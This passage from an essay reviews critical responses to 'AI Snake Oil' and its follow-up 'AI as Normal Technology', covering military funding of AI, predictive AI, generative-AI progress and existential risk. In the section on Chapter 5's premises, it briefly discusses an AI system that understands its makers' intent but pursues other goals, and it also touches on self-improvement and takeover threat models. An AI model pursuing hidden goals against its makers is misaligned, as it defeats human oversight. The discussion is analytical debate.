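Furman also detects in the book a nostalgia for public provision, non-profits and small companies. When the authors point out that public money built the early internet, he answers that hardly anybody could use it until it was privatised. They doubt that profit-seeking companies will pay for research into how AI works, but Furman expects well-funded ones to do so whenever it gives them an advantage, a prediction that can be tested.

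### Who controls AI, and what for

Ongweso grants that the authors explain the technology clearly and deflate a lot of hype. He objects in The New Republic that someone can know whether a system works without knowing who controls it or for what purpose.

Ongweso begins with the book's history of AI, in which excited researchers promise too much, funders invest heavily, and funding falls when the results disappoint. He thinks this leaves out the most important funder, the US military and intelligence agencies. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and the CIA used it from 1960 to 1964 to identify military targets. Many pioneers of the field worked at or through the RAND Corporation, a Cold War research institute. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded major university laboratories. According to Ongweso, the book omits RAND and mentions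 DARPA only for its part in the early internet. He concludes that AI research keeps returning to surveillance, prediction and social control because of these origins.

The omission is real and leaves a gap in a history of the field, but the conclusion does not clearly follow from it. Ongweso puts the conclusion as a rhetorical question and offers no evidence that companies now build hiring software because of what the Navy wanted in 1958. The wish to save on staff would explain the software just as well.

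Ongweso's argument about buyers is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the demand for snake oil to broken institutions, but he asks about institutions that are working as intended. He says that police departments are well funded, and that border and military forces want surveillance and control. If software gives them an objective-looking reason for what they already meant to do, evidence that it predicts badly won't deter them. He adds that American universities are short of money because conservatives set out to defund them, and that admitting students by lottery would not reverse this.

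One of the book's own cases fits this account better than it fits the authors' explanation. An insurer stopped paying for an 85-year-old's care on the day an algorithm had named. The insurer was not obviously a broken institution, and an overoptimistic forecast saved it money. But the authors also say that software gives institutions an excuse, so their view is closer to Ongweso's than he acknowledges. An excuse can also have good effects. The economist Alex Albright found that when judges received lenient recommendations, lenient bail decisions in marginal cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation may take less of the blame if the defendant reoffends.

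Ongweso finally argues that because the book misses the larger problems, it can offer only small remedies, such as vague calls for antitrust enforcement and a new labour movement. He wants to know who should own AI, how society should fund it and who should get the computing power. He also faults the authors for suggesting that people who object to AI in hiring can choose not to apply to employers that use it, which is little help to anyone who badly needs a job.

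But Ongweso is unfair to say that the authors seem to think the main problem is hype. Boulter quotes them as "not okay" with leaving AI's future to "the people currently in charge", and they blame companies for closing their products to scrutiny. Ongweso reports that they regard the exploitation of labour as AI's greatest tangible risk. They also discuss how industries capture their regulators, and The Book Review mentions their fairly bold proposal to tax AI to fund the arts. These measures would restrain or tax the present owners of AI without replacing them. That is a defect only if you want different owners, and Furman, who reads the authors as hostile to capitalism, evidently does not.

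### Other gaps

Alexya Martinez, reviewing the book for Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly in March 2025, objected to its focus on the West and wrote that the authors "do not fully explore how AI impacts other countries". They do write about the Kenyan annotators, and about Ethiopia, whose 83 languages were more than Facebook could afford to moderate. But in both cases, people in poorer countries appear as workers for American companies or as victims of their neglect. These examples don't show how such countries build, buy or regulate AI themselves, so the criticism seems fair.

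Boulter's complaint that the authors ignore AI's effect on thinking is part of a broader complaint that they say too little about how AI affects the production of knowledge. He wanted them to ask what AI tools are "saying to and about humanity" as well as what they do. This criticism concerns the book's scope, and a guide to which products work could reasonably leave the question to others. *Perplexity*, Trevor Quirk's July 2025 review for The Hedgehog Review, asks why it is not enough for technology to relieve people of drudgery, which is even further from the authors' purpose.

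## Did the book underrate generative AI and its risks?

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor expected too little of generative AI, and others think they worried too little about its risks. You can accept either objection without the other, though people often treat them as one. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most office work may expect no catastrophe, while even modest progress may alarm someone who fears engineered viruses. By late 2026 there was a great deal of evidence about AI's progress, but the argument about extinction concerns something that has not happened.

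### Doubts about progress

Joshua Rothman doubted the authors' scepticism before the book went on sale. *In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?* (Rothman, 2024), an August essay in The New Yorker, discussed the book alongside *The AI Mirror* by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Rothman called all three authors "deeply skeptical" about today's AI compared with many technologists, and added, "Perhaps they shouldn't be."

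His reasons mostly concern whether AI can have a mind. Some experts, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, think it may already make sense to say that an AI has emotions or a point of view. Companies are spending billions, and perhaps they will build systems with memories, goals and moral commitments. This is a fair challenge to Vallor, who argues that a chatbot cannot love anybody because it isn't alive. It has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's case, which doesn't depend on whether machines feel anything.

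Rothman's examples from the book are also all failures of predictive AI. One involves Retorio, interview software that could score a candidate differently for wearing glasses. The authors are deeply sceptical of such products, but Rothman leaves out their much warmer view of ChatGPT.

Furman's criticism was milder. He found the authors "more skeptical about progress in AI than I would be", but said he had no strong convictions about who was right.

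Just after publication, the authors answered readers who asked why they didn't recognise AI's benefits. "We do!" they wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that snake oil sells because other AI is so useful, and that people stop calling something AI once it works reliably, as with spell check, web search and robot vacuum cleaners. They also repeated that they were broadly positive about generative AI in the long run.

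That answers Rothman but not Furman, because someone can find ChatGPT very useful and still badly underestimate its successors. The authors also defended the book by saying they had written every chapter to stay relevant for five years. A little over half of that period has passed, counting from the final manuscript of January 2024.

The law professor Paul Ohm has a good explanation for why readers disagree about how sceptical the book is. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, he considered the book together with the authors' later essays and called it "two books in one". The first describes plenty of snake oil in predictive AI, while the second is "surprisingly bullish" about generative AI. Ohm blames the publisher's marketing department for a title that describes only half of the contents. This is probably unfair, since Narayanan had used the phrase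 for his talk in 2019.

### Praise for Chapter 5, and a missing review

Even readers who disliked other parts of the book praised its chapter on existential risk. Furman, who thought the recommendations "deeply misguided", called the chapter "masterful" and wanted it to be widely read. It was Timothy B. Lee's favourite chapter, and he named its outlook the "Princeton School of AI Safety" in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee studied computer science at Princeton and says he had already made some of the same arguments in the newsletter. His praise therefore suggests that the chapter put the sceptics' case well, but not that it changed anybody's mind.

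AI safety writers seem never to have reviewed the book at length. The closest thing to a review is a 73-minute Doom Debates podcast episode from October 2024, *“AI Snake Oil” Prof. Arvind Narayanan Can't See AGI Coming*. Its host, Liron Shapira, responds to an interview Narayanan gave about the book. He complains that Narayanan treats AI as "normal technology like the internet" and never brings up the impact or urgency of AGI. His complaint is about the interview, since the book spends a chapter on the subject.

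The phrase "normal technology" reappeared six months later in the title of an essay, which drew many more replies from the safety side. Some of these replies are also relevant to Chapter 5, but they respond to a different and more developed argument.

### How well do the premises hold up?

The premise about misunderstood goals is the easiest to attack because it doesn't address a system's motivation. It answers the crudest stories, in which a machine turns the world into paper clips because it takes an instruction literally. But in *The superintelligent will* (2012), which the authors cite in their later essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A system could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, much as a fraudster understands what the victim wants.

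The authors also expect people with AI to be a match for any AI acting alone. Their reason, in a passage Lee quotes, is that people owe their power mainly to technology and only secondarily to their brains. They note that prehistoric people could shape their environment only slightly better than animals could. This is true, but chimpanzees have had just as long to develop technology, so brains must be a large part of why humans have it.

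*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong to the later essay, draws a parallel with chess, whose history is awkward for the book's authors. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a program could beat a program playing alone, but today the person adds nothing. Chess is a narrow, closed domain, and people may keep contributing in other fields for much longer, though this is not guaranteed.

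The same reply calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that defenders keep up with attackers comes from software, where a developer can find a bug first and send everyone a fix, which isn't possible with human bodies. They seem to recognise this, since to guard against viruses they advise securing laboratories and components rather than relying on better AI. Laboratories can already make such viruses, but AI could still increase the danger by enabling more people to make one. The two sides are closer here than their titles suggest, because an AI-assisted pandemic would most likely involve human misuse, which the book says we should fear most.

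The largest disagreement is over AI that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as the latest step in a process of automation that began with compilers, which turn readable code into ones and zeros. Lee goes further, suggesting that AI development may already be so automated by the time AGI arrives that AGI has little left to speed up.

A simple calculation supports the opposite view. Suppose that building a new model takes a team 100 days, and that software then does 90 days' worth of that work almost instantly. The team now needs 10 days, so progress is ten times faster. If software also does nine of the remaining ten days' work, progress becomes ten times faster again, even though this second step automated only a tenth as much work as the first. Automating the last of the human work therefore makes the most difference.

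The example assumes human labour is the only thing that takes time. If experiments and scarce computing power also slow researchers down, automating the researchers will achieve much less. So the analogy with compilers doesn't settle whether AI progress will suddenly accelerate.

### From the book to "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The word "normal" is misleading, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

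Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay soon became the most influential thing either of them had done. In that post they renamed their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after the essay, explaining that they now wanted to write about the medium-term future instead of the present and near term. They are also expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027.

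The essay divides technological change into three stages. In Ohm's example, creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A company can speed up invention by buying more chips, but innovation and diffusion depend on people changing how they work, which takes time.

The essay extends Chapter 5, which argued mainly that AI's abilities would grow slowly. It adds that the effects can be slow to arrive even if the abilities come quickly. Ohm does not clearly separate these two claims when he uses the ladder of generality as a metaphor for slow adoption. In the book, the ladder describes what computers can do, so fast technical progress is evidence against the claim that we are low on the ladder, but not against slow adoption.

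But slow diffusion is a much better argument about jobs than about catastrophe. Cautious law firms will delay the automation of legal work, whereas a criminal with a dangerous model doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

The authors also argue that it is too early to legislate against superintelligence. They compare this to trying to foresee electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Ohm notes that they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws on deepfakes or lost jobs. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff", so their advice to wait depends on that forecast. If AI advances faster than they expect, there may be no time to legislate later.

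The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees most about speed. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it "can't possibly do" no longer matter. Even the earliest of those years is still to come.

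Other people object mainly to the word "normal". Watters rejects it on behalf of critics in education. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects for nearly the opposite reason. Its author would favour legal rights for humanlike machine minds and finds it hard to see their arrival as normal.

### Who has to prove what?

Ohm likes the word because it puts the burden of proof on those who say the next few decades will be unlike anything in history. He allows that they may turn out to be right, "but I am not betting on it". Three months later, the blogger theahura (2026) argued in *AI is not a normal technology* that the burden had shifted to sceptics. It was once reasonable to assume that AI could not do a task until someone showed that it could, but after so many successes, theahura wants sceptics to explain why any human task should stay out of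 reach. The post also suggests that AI might learn the remaining tasks by training on recordings that people are paid to make of themselves working.

The suggestion directly challenges Chapter 5's argument about tacit knowledge. Recordings might well capture how a skilled nurse or electrician works. They would not help with another of the authors' examples, experiments on people such as drug trials, because the knowledge doesn't exist until someone runs the trial.

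A burden of proof is a poor guide to how much precaution to take, even if Ohm is right that the predictions of upheaval are unproven. Governments prepare for many disasters that nobody can prove will happen.

Ohm mainly criticises the authors for relying too much on resilience and saying too little about how AI strengthens people who already have too much power. He thinks the book's main message is that those who now run AI should not decide its future, but he finds that this fervour fades in the later essays, which propose research funding, early warning systems and more competition. Ohm is kinder to the book than Ongweso, who found it too timid, but both want the authors to ask who profits. Ohm also considers this a safety question, because he thinks a small group of investors with money at stake is the obvious reason AGI might do runaway harm.

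### What progress since 2024 has changed

The philosopher Dan Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics and broadly sympathises with them, which makes his evidence against them more persuasive. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. During 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

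Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have improved just as strikingly. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. According to Williams, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. It therefore grows slightly more than threefold a year at the older rate, and eightfold to sixteenfold at the newer one.

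These results count most heavily against the book's remark that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". The authors gave no dates and never said how many rungs there were, so nobody can show that they missed a forecast. But few people who read that sentence in 2024 would have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two years later. Progress may still have come step by step, as the authors said it would, but it has come much faster than the book's tone suggests.

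The comparison with a better compiler also looks weaker now. Williams reports METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This could still be the smooth acceleration that Lee predicted.

The book's explanation of why chatbots can be fluent but wrong has also dated. The authors wrote that chatbots have no source of truth during training. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives the models such a source in mathematics and programming.

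The authors now base much of their case on the difference between tasks like these and other tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organisation, STABL, and describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In the authors' own project, leading AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

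This echoes Narayanan's 2019 slides, which attributed the success of face recognition to the existence of a right answer. But the easily checked tasks have turned out to include some of the hardest problems people have ever attempted, so the distinction is less reassuring than it was. The authors are also testing their own thesis. To their credit, they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, and the results could contradict it.

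They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously, a change from calling AGI a long-term possibility. They still claim that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Their discussion of self-driving cars shows the change in emphasis. The book used the cars as an example of how slowly machines learn about the real world. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues mentioned them as a technology that is already safer than human drivers but meets public resistance.

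In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics". He defended the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes the future very different from the past. The AI Futures Project could accept that statement, because it disagrees with him only about whether and when such a break will come. Williams thinks the sceptics' arguments show at most that AI will change the world more slowly and less completely than its prophets expect. He adds that governments have to take the alternative seriously because none of these arguments is decisive.

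This progress doesn't show whether an algorithm can predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job. In August 2026, Narayanan told Fortune's Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, that his snake oil criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, but he remained sceptical of high-stakes predictions about people.

Anyone clever enough can find a mathematical proof, but if the book is right, much of what decides a person's future is missing from the data and can't be recovered by cleverness. Repeating the Fragile Families Challenge with the best models of 2026 would be a good test. If they clearly beat the four-variable formula, that would be strong evidence against the claim that predictive AI "will likely never work".
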